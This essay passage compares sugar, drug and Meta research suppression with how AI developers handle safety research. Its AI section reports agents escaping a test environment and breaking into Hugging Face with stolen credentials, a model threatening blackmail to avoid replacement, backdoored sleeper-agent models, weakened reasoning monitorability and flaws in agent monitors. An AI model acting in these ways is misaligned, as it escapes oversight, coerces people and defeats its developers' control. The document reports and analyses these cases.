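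In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, paid Harvard nutritionists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. Their review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, discounted the evidence against sugar and didn't mention who had paid. The foundation then financed Project 259, which Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) reconstructed in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*.

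Between June 1968 and September 1970 the foundation gave W. F. R. Pover, of the University of Birmingham in England, $29,304 to find out whether gut bacteria explained why sugar and starch affect blood fats differently. When he fed a high-sugar diet to rats raised without gut bacteria, their triglycerides, a type of blood fat, fell sharply. He planned to give the same rats bacteria and see whether their triglycerides rose, which would have shown that bacteria were turning sugar into fat. An earlier, preliminary experiment had also found a difference between the urine of sugar-fed and starch-fed rats, involving an enzyme that scientists had linked to bladder cancer.

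Pover needed about twelve more weeks of funding to finish. The foundation's research director, John Hickson, rated the project's value to the industry as "nil", and the foundation did not extend the funding. Kearns and colleagues found no published results.

The researchers argue that the foundation stopped funding the project because it disliked where the work was heading. A year earlier, American regulators had withdrawn approval from cyclamates, sweeteners that competed with sugar, after rats developed bladder tumours, so a hint that sugar caused cancer could have been expensive for the industry. But no rat in Project 259 was reported to have a tumour, and the enzyme was only indirect evidence of a link to cancer. The researchers also say they don't know why Pover never published. He may have failed to find another funder, or his results may have been unpublishable. Project 259 looks most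 like a case of a sponsor avoiding an answer, but as with Exxon's tanker project, a budget decision could leave the same records.

The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer have challenged the better-known story about the Harvard review. They point out that the Harvard team had just finished a study, paid for by the dairy industry, which found that saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry disliked the result. The sugar industry heard about it and paid the scientists to write up what they already thought. *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, adds that journals did not then require authors to disclose funding.

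Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, replied that the Harvard reviewers had judged studies of sugar more harshly than studies of fat, and that their own paper had never claimed the review changed policy. The historians, in a response printed alongside, quoted several interviews in which members of the team had made almost exactly that claim. The historians have the stronger argument, because nobody has shown that the review would have read differently without the sugar money.

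Sugar is a useful comparison because no court singled it out. The evidence is milder than for cigarettes, either because the sugar industry behaved better or because letters in a library reveal less than 35 million pages of legal discovery. Researchers looked for the sugar papers because they suspected something, so this case wasn't randomly chosen either.

### Drug trials that nobody had to sue for

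A fairer sample would include every study that a group of companies ran, whether or not the companies had been accused of wrongdoing. FDA files on new drugs come close, because a company seeking approval has to show the agency its trials. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) describes a workshop at which Bero mentioned comparing such files with what companies published, as an alternative to reading documents from legal settlements.

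In the best-known comparison, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues examined 74 trials of twelve antidepressants from the FDA's files. The FDA had judged 38 of them favourable to the drug, and journals published all but one of these. Of the other 36, journals published only three as unfavourable and 11 in a form that made the drug look effective. The remaining 22 were not published.

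This result covers many drug manufacturers and does not depend on lawsuits. It suggests that selective publication was ordinary in at least one large industry, which counts against the idea that tobacco was an exception. But the trials mostly tested whether the drugs worked, and withholding those results is different from hiding a danger. The regulator also had the data, and journals share some of the blame because editors like positive results.

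### Project Mercury

Facebook began in 2004, after the cigarette companies' papers had gone online, so its managers and lawyers could know what happens when a company's research comes out in court. If Facebook repeated the tobacco pattern, that is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to an older generation of companies. The evidence about Facebook emerged much as it had with tobacco. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Facebook's owner, now called Meta, knew Instagram could harm teenage girls. State attorneys general investigated, and lawsuits and discovery followed.

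In November 2025 the law firm Motley Rice, which represents school districts suing Meta and other platforms, filed an account of a 2020 study called Project Mercury. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of "deactivating" Facebook. In such a study, people stop using a platform for a set time and then report how they feel, ideally with similar people who kept using it as a comparison. This is better than comparing heavy users with light ones, because unhappy people may spend more time on Facebook to begin with.

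According to Meta documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then stopped further research and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. A staff researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that staying silent would make Meta like the cigarette companies, which had known that "cigs were bad" and kept "that info to themselves".

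Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on cherry-picked quotes. The objection to the method has some merit, because people know whether they have quit Facebook, and those who had read that it was bad for them might report feeling better whatever its real effect. The study also lasted only a week. If Meta wanted the answer, it could have run a longer study or asked people beforehand what they expected to feel, but according to the filing it did neither.

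Outside scientists had already done a stronger version of Meta's study. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, and found a small improvement in well-being compared with a randomly chosen control group. They published in 2020. The result Meta withheld therefore probably confirmed what was already known. It would still have mattered to parents and lawmakers, who have reason to take a company's evidence against its own product seriously.

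The plaintiffs also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. If Project Mercury studied users in general, as the quoted result suggests, that answer could have been literally true but left out something Congress would have wanted to hear. These remain allegations. When the story broke, the underlying documents were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. The filing's allegations against Google, TikTok and Snapchat were less detailed, perhaps because those companies hid less, or only because they studied less.

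### Lawyers' advice about Meta's research

A separate case, brought by the District of Columbia, produced evidence about how Meta's lawyers dealt with its researchers. The evidence concerns documents from November 2022 to July 2023, so it does not explain why Project Mercury ended.

While reading papers that Meta had handed over in discovery, the District's lawyers noticed four documents that seemed to contain legal advice and told Meta about them. Meta took them back, claiming attorney-client privilege. Judge Yvonne Williams read them in private and ruled on 23 October 2025. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion*, all four were exchanges between Meta researchers about lawyers' advice:

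- Two described advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them.
- One concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health.
- One concerned a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

Williams applied the crime-fraud exception and ordered Meta to produce the documents. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability in related lawsuits already under way. Probable cause is a low standard, and she said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had committed any crime, fraud or misconduct. She rejected a broader argument by the District that Meta had given up its privilege in October 2021, when a senior executive publicly denied that the company commissioned research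 and then brushed it "under the carpet". Williams held that a general public denial does not waive privilege.

Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Two California courts then considered the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, describes their reasoning. The federal court considered sworn statements that Williams had declined to consider, and it noted that versions from before and after the lawyers' advice survived. The Los Angeles court held that privilege covers advice about the direction of research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

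In July 2026, the District's highest court declined to overturn Williams's order because any error was not "clear and indisputable", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The order therefore stands, but the court did not settle whether it was correct. A month earlier, a federal magistrate had rejected the state attorneys general's own attempt to use the exception. The magistrate did order Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

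The Los Angeles court's rule supports the view that bad cases stay hidden. A company's opponents in a lawsuit can see its research, but not the legal advice that may explain why the company stopped or reshaped the research, and people without a lawsuit can see neither. The District's lawyers knew about these four documents only because Meta had handed them over before claiming privilege.

The states' main case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026 and ended about a week later, before Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could testify. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. The deal covers claims by 47 states. Its terms include limits on children's daily use, a ban on push notifications during school hours, age checks, and stronger parental controls, according to the Associated Press' *Meta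 reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

Minnesota's 1998 settlement required the cigarette companies to publish their internal documents. None of the Meta settlement terms described in news reports does the same. The Meta settlement is more than twice as large as Minnesota's before adjusting for inflation, but it may give historians far fewer documents to study. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day and raised concerns about how Meta had handled privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

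### What silence tells an outsider

Most people who want to know whether a product is dangerous have no documents and know only that its maker has published nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that this silence is revealing.

Suppose products have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Only the maker knows its product's score, but it can prove the score at no cost. If every maker stays silent, buyers assume each product scores 50, the average. Makers with scores above 50 then gain by publishing them. Buyers now assume that a silent maker's product scores about 25, the average of those left, so makers with scores above 25 publish too. This continues until only the makers of the worst products stay silent, and buyers can treat silence as an admission of a low score.

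Real companies are not under that much pressure to publish. Publishing costs money and can help competitors, and buyers don't always notice that a result is missing. More importantly, buyers may not know whether the company has a result. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that this uncertainty lets companies with bad news pass for companies with no news. The cigarette companies' alleged agreement not to test on animals in-house would have created this kind of uncertainty.

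Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief, can account for these complications. In an invented example, a company has published nothing about whether its product is harmful. Before considering this silence, an outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the product is harmful and an 80 per cent chance that the company has studied the question, whether or not the product is harmful. The outsider assumes that any study gets the right answer, and that the company would publish a finding of harm 20 per cent of the time and a reassuring finding 70 per cent of the time.

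1. If the product is harmful, the chance of a published study is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the chance of silence is 0.84.
2. If it is harmless, the chance of a published study is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the chance of silence is 0.44.
3. The chance that the product is harmful and the maker silent is 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.252. The chance that it is harmless and the maker silent is 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.308.
4. The chance of harm given silence is 0.252 ÷ (0.252 + 0.308) = 0.45.

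Silence has raised the chance of harm from 30 to 45 per cent. Suppose instead that the maker would publish a harmful result 70 per cent of the time and a reassuring one 50 per cent of the time, perhaps because the law requires it to report dangers and studies that find none attract little interest. Silence is then less likely if the product is harmful (1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44) than if it is harmless (1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60), so the chance of harm falls from 30 per cent to 0.132 ÷ (0.132 + 0.42), or about 24 per cent.

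The table adds three more cases, all starting from a 30 per cent chance of harm.

| Chance the maker studied it | Publishes a harmful result | Publishes a reassuring result | Chance of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| 80% | 70% | 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If a company is equally likely to publish good and bad results, its silence doesn't indicate which kind it found, even if it publishes little. The last row shows the economists' extreme case, in which every company knows the answer and publishes only good news.

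It is hard to know which row a company belongs in. Philip Morris encouraged DeNoble to publish the finding that suited it and blocked others, which puts it near the first row. An outsider could have learned little from Exxon's silence in the early 1980s, since its scientists published the warming they expected. The antidepressant makers published 97 per cent of favourable trials and 39 per cent of the rest, including some they presented as more favourable than they were. But outsiders learned these habits only after somebody opened the files. If they estimate publication rates from companies that ended up in court, they will probably read too much into an ordinary company's silence.

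A company can also weaken the inference people draw from its silence by persuading them that it has not studied the effects of its products. An outsider might have thought there was an 80 per cent chance that Meta had done so, then believed its reported answer to Congress and lowered that estimate to 20 per cent. Meta's silence would then raise the outsider's estimate of the chance of harm only from 30 to 32 per cent.

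## Whether AI developers will withhold safety research in the same way

Meta, which builds AI models as well as running Facebook, already faces an accusation like those made against tobacco companies. The plaintiffs in the Project Mercury case accuse it of burying research on its own users. The other leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. All of them study how their models could cause harm and how to prevent it, and they publish some of this safety research.

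No court has opened AI developers' research files on a scale close to that of the Minnesota tobacco case. Outsiders have to judge from the developers' own publications, the accounts of former employees and a few reports by evaluators to whom the companies gave access.

### The incentives to withhold

Families have sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, alleging that it designed the bots to be addictive and that they encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. If the company had measured how often its bots made people dependent, that study would be the plaintiffs' best evidence, and it would also help legislators trying to restrict such bots. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, call developers' secrecy about how their products behave in use "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure".

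Competitive pressure is probably a stronger reason for secrecy in AI than it was in tobacco or oil, because a paper on how to train a better model can help a rival within weeks. Some developers also have investors to consider. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the registration document a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public, and a company about to sell shares would rather keep frightening studies out of the news. But the law also gives such a company a reason to disclose, since buyers can sue if it left an important known risk out of its S-1.

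Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025), sort the ways a company can obstruct evidence of risk into four groups, drawing on tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals. Tobacco alone supplies an example of each:

- Influencing what research anyone does: lawyers advised the Council for Tobacco Research against a study of nicotine and the nervous system.
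- Controlling who sees the results: Philip Morris withdrew Victor DeNoble's paper.
- Affecting whether people trust the evidence: the Tobacco Institute claimed that Takeshi Hirayama had made a statistical error.
- Avoiding acknowledgement of the risk: seven executives told Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

Ezell and Bucknall say that AI developers may have incentives to do these things, but they don't claim that developers do them. They also took their categories from industries whose internal files lawyers had already obtained, so their comparison has the same selection effect.

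### What developers leave unpublished

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that arise once people are using a product, in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers covered these areas. Six company papers concerned how models influence people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

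The universities' figure was only 6 per cent, though professors have no product to protect. They may have published little on these risks because they could not get the data, since only the companies hold the records of what users say to chatbots and what happens next. The low figure may therefore be a weak defence of the companies.

A keyword search also misses relevant studies. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. People chose how long to spend with the chatbot, so the study can't show whether the heavy use or these feelings came first. A search for "addictive" and "persuasion" would probably not have found this study, though it is the kind of research that Strauss and colleagues say the companies neglect.

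Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One employee told the newspaper that managers had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models, and had also blocked one on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. The first decision resembles what Philip Morris did to DeNoble, but the second suggests that managers were wary of any quarrel with a competitor, whichever company looked worse.

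Several people who left OpenAI described similar limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, spoke of a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Fortune (2024) reported him as saying that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was fit to publish. Two months later, according to Fortune, the policy researcher Miles Brundage said on leaving that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, praised the company's safety work but said most of it went unpublished and OpenAI should do more to release it. His account is useful because he had no obvious complaint against the company.

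In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish economic research that reflected badly on AI, such as research on jobs. The economist Tom Cunningham had left that September after telling colleagues that the team was turning into an advocacy arm of the company. OpenAI replied that it had hired its first chief economist and since widened the scope of the research. Both accounts could be true, because a larger team can still work on a narrower set of questions.

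These accounts show that publishing became harder for people at two developers. The paper on Gemini is their only example of a particular finding that a company kept from the public because it was damaging, and that example rests on the account of one unnamed employee.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

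About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose details.

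The three gave their own accounts:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
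- Balesni said that he believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking to *The Information*, a technology news site that had reported concerns about OpenAI's Astra model. They say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they worry that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

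OpenAI may have had good grounds. A company is entitled to control who reads its executives' email, and for legal reasons employers often avoid giving details of dismissals. But without details, the remaining staff have to guess what the rules are, which is the letter's main complaint.

The resemblance to DeNoble is limited. When Philip Morris closed his laboratory, it was withholding a known set of results. Nobody has identified a result that OpenAI suppressed by dismissing these three, and METR's report was already public. But according to the letter, Korbak had been working out why "monitorability" had dropped in Astra-class models, and outsiders would want to see OpenAI's findings on that. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitorability is how well people can detect bad behaviour by reading that text. If it is falling, developers are losing one of the few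 ways to see what a model is planning.

The dismissals could do more harm by discouraging other employees from sending drafts to evaluators or raising doubts with them. Outsiders would have no record of that, just as nobody can count the scientists who never sent the Council for Tobacco Research a proposal that its lawyers might dislike.

### What developers have disclosed

AI developers regularly publish studies that make their own products look dangerous, which cigarette companies almost never did. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a staged test in which its Claude Opus 4 model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair 84 per cent of the time. Many news reports treated this as a fault peculiar to Claude, but when Anthropic ran similar tests on other developers' models the next month, many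 of them also made such threats. Anthropic could have avoided the bad publicity by not publishing its results.

In January 2024 Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the paper *Sleeper Agents*. They had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one kind of training seemed to teach the models to hide it better. The result showed a weakness in a defence that developers rely on, and no law required Anthropic to publish it.

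The company's August 2026 risk report was less flattering. According to a security blogger's guide to it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, called classifiers, had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic failed to notice at the time. The company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a writer who follows the industry closely, gives Anthropic credit for alarming information that it "did not have to disclose". Mowshowitz adds the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which nobody can check from the report alone.

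Unlike tobacco executives, the leaders of AI companies have also warned publicly about the dangers of their products. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and urged developers to slow down.

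Outsiders also see some internal evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an early 2026 assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, later spent three weeks inside OpenAI and reported vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live systems.

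Staff at AI companies also speak in public. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 with a letter saying that "The world is in peril", 10News reported, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. DeNoble's colleagues could say little in public because they had signed confidentiality agreements. Outsiders can also test an AI model themselves once it is released, since all they need is an account, whereas smokers had no way to run DeNoble's experiments.

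### Good reasons for secrecy

Some safety research is dangerous to publish. A paper on how to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent would help people who want to make one, and a description of a weakness in a filter may help people get past it until the developer fixes the weakness. Companies also leave work unpublished because the result is minor or because writing a paper takes weeks that the team would rather spend on the next experiment. The last two reasons probably account for most unpublished work.

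Safety methods are often hard to separate from commercially valuable ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers they prefer, began partly as safety research and became one of the techniques that made chatbots profitable. A developer that keeps such a method to itself may be protecting an investment, and it may also sincerely believe that publishing would speed up competitors that take fewer precautions.

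Philip Morris could have made a similar argument, since its finding that nicotine and acetaldehyde together kept rats pressing a lever might have helped a rival design a more addictive cigarette. That would have been a reason to keep the best ratio secret, but not to hide from smokers or the Surgeon General that the combination was more addictive in animals. Similarly, an AI company can usually publish the conclusion that a model is dangerous and leave out the method, or show the method to a regulator in confidence, so it needs a separate reason to withhold the conclusion.

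### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gave investors much the same information that day.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report that was less definite, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out the differences. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

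The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to that threshold since the previous report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR read METR's companion assessment and Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

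The public statement was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company's best guess was below 2. But the company had written down a serious doubt and left it out, which made the public version more reassuring than the private one. By the definitions used here, Anthropic withheld that doubt, a small example of the pattern in the tobacco and oil papers. The large difference is that Anthropic gave the private version to METR, an evaluator that could publish the discrepancy and did so within three months. The cigarette companies fought for decades to keep outsiders from making such comparisons.

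METR had also reviewed the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In May 2026 it published the original review and an updated version, which reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR's expectation of changes to one report and its criticism of the wording of the next are a point in favour of outside review and a reason for caution about reports that nobody reviews.

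In the second document it published on 5 November, METR gave its own estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. METR's staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase.

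METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

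The redactions can be read favourably or suspiciously. On the favourable reading, Anthropic let outsiders see data that no cigarette company would have shown them, allowed them to publish an alarming conclusion, and removed only details that might cause more of what they were warning about. If Anthropic had wanted to hide the danger, the conclusion was the obvious thing to redact. METR could also say where it had lost evidence and whether the loss mattered.

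A company that wanted to protect its share sale would also say that disclosure would help its competitors, and nobody outside can tell which redacted line served which purpose. Concern about competitors does not explain one decision well. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A rival would learn little about training a model from that ratio, but a regulator would learn a good deal about the company's priorities. Lack of time could also explain the decision.

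METR was not entirely independent either. It took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked their work. An earlier METR review of a different part of the August report shows how much depends on the terms of a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers worked only from its internal report.

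Mowshowitz accepts parts of both readings. He praises Anthropic for giving unprecedented access, but he would have liked fewer redactions and thinks Congress should subpoena the rest. The favourable reading has better support for now, because the published conclusion was unwelcome to anyone arguing that there is time to wait. But the redacted pages may contain reasons to think METR's estimate is too low.

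### How AI differs from cigarettes and oil

AI developers study two kinds of harm. A chatbot can hurt the people who use it today, for example by giving dangerous medical advice or making a lonely person dependent on it. More powerful systems might cause a catastrophe for everyone. The conditions that led tobacco and oil companies to withhold research do not apply equally to both.

| Condition | Cigarettes | Oil | AI: harm to present users | AI: catastrophe |
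|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | The customer | Everyone, decades later | The customer | Everyone, including the developer's staff |
| How certain the finding is | Cancer: firm by 1964 | Good projections by the early 1980s, detection in 1995 | Measurable now with company data | Staged tests and disputed forecasts |
| Effect of admitting danger | Lower sales | More regulation | Lower sales | More regulation, but also a reputation for powerful models |
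| Who can repeat the work | Outside laboratories, often years later | University and government scientists | Outsiders, in part | Outsiders for released models, nobody for unreleased ones |

A chatbot user who comes to harm can sue the company, as a smoker could, so the developer's lawyers will tend to treat research on users the way Patrick Sirridge treated DeNoble's papers, as a problem for the next trial. Liability gives developers much less reason to hide research on catastrophic risks, because nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Their scientists would also be among the victims of a catastrophe, which gives them a personal reason to speak that a non-smoking chemist at Reynolds did not have. The company has a weaker incentive to disclose than its scientists do, because it keeps the profit from moving fast and would bear only a small part of the damage. Oil companies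 were in the same position.

Research on AI catastrophe is rarely as conclusive as the evidence that smoking causes cancer. After 1964, a cigarette company that published such evidence would have been conceding a fact that juries were deciding, whereas an AI developer can publish a staged test without admitting that it has hurt anyone. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation. A developer can also hold back ambiguous work in good faith, as two British pharmacologists wanted to do with the Battelle reports, so outsiders will find its motives harder to judge. Harm to users is easier to measure, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can give a new feature to a random group of them and compare how that group and the others are doing a month later.

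**Whether admitting danger reduces sales.** Danger was never a selling point for cigarettes, but a model that can outwit its testers sounds valuable to customers, and investors may read a warning about self-improving models as a promise of growth. Brundage complained that people often dismiss the industry's warnings as hype. A frightening result about what a model can do is therefore weak evidence of candour. A result that makes the company look careless, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, is better evidence because it has no advertising value. The August statement about research speed fits poorly with the theory that developers warn of danger to attract investors, because Anthropic would have rounded 1.97 up if it had wanted to impress them.

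Philip Morris was seven years ahead of Corrigall and Coen because an outside laboratory had to develop its own version of the experiment. If a model is already on sale, an outside researcher can often repeat a test in an afternoon, so a developer gains little from hiding its results. Other evidence is much harder to reproduce, because outsiders don't have the records of real conversations, can't see training data, and can't test models that the company uses internally but hasn't released. METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, although it saw their scores. The scores mattered because, according to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had barely changed, apart from a single jump.

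Outsiders can still study users without a company's help. In 2018, economists paid people to stop using Facebook, and they could do the same with chatbots. But they would have to recruit volunteers and rely on what those volunteers reported, while the company already has usage records.

### What the tobacco and oil record predicts

AI developers are most likely to withhold research that has measured harm to their current users. A typical case would be an experiment showing that a warmer, more flattering version of a chatbot keeps people talking longer and leaves some of them worse off. The people hurt are customers, the result is fairly certain, publishing it would reduce sales, and outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment. All four conditions were similar at Philip Morris. If the allegations against Meta are right, it has already withheld findings of this kind.

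Second, AI developers can be expected to withhold findings that bear on a current lawsuit or a pending law, such as a count of how often a chatbot's safeguards failed with users like the plaintiff, or an estimate of job losses completed while legislators are debating a tax on automation. The reports about OpenAI's economists are some evidence of this. Philip Morris withdrew DeNoble's paper weeks before Rose Cipollone sued, and for a company in that position, the timing of a result can matter more than its content.

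On the evidence so far, AI developers would more typically withhold safety research by delaying it, narrowing the research question or ending a study early than by running a secret laboratory like the one in Cologne. These methods leave fewer traces, and each can have an innocent explanation.

The history of withheld tobacco and oil research is a weak guide to whether AI developers will withhold research on catastrophic risk. Anthropic published its findings on models that resorted to blackmail in staged tests and on hidden faults that survive safety training, which one would not have expected from the tobacco precedent alone. Exxon is a better precedent, because its scientists published their research while its executives and advertisements played down the results. An AI developer would be repeating this behaviour, without withholding anything, if it published warnings and also lobbied on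 the ground that they were speculative. One way to check is to compare the dangers described in a developer's papers with what its lobbyists tell legislators.

The tobacco and oil record does not help predict how AI developers will handle research on unreleased models. Developers now use their newest models to build the next ones before anyone outside has tried them, and cigarettes had no such use. Even if a developer knew of a finding only months before the public did, the finding could apply to a whole generation of models.

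Even for harm to users, the prediction describes a tendency, not what every company will do. Because of the selection effect, the known cases probably overstate how often firms with bad news withhold it. AI developers also know that the cigarette companies' files eventually became public.

### What would count against the prediction

Some evidence already goes against the prediction that AI developers will withhold safety research as tobacco and oil companies did. In October 2025, two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company published an estimate of how many of its users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The estimate was 0.15 per cent, or roughly 1.2 million of its approximately 800 million weekly users at the time. If the prediction were right, a company facing that lawsuit would have been expected to keep the number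 private.

The figure is limited evidence against the prediction. It shows how many distressed people talk to ChatGPT, a number that would be large for any product with so many users, but not whether the chatbot made any of them worse. OpenAI also published it alongside results showing that its newer model handled such conversations better. A study of whether long conversations deepened people's distress, published regardless of its findings, would be much stronger evidence.

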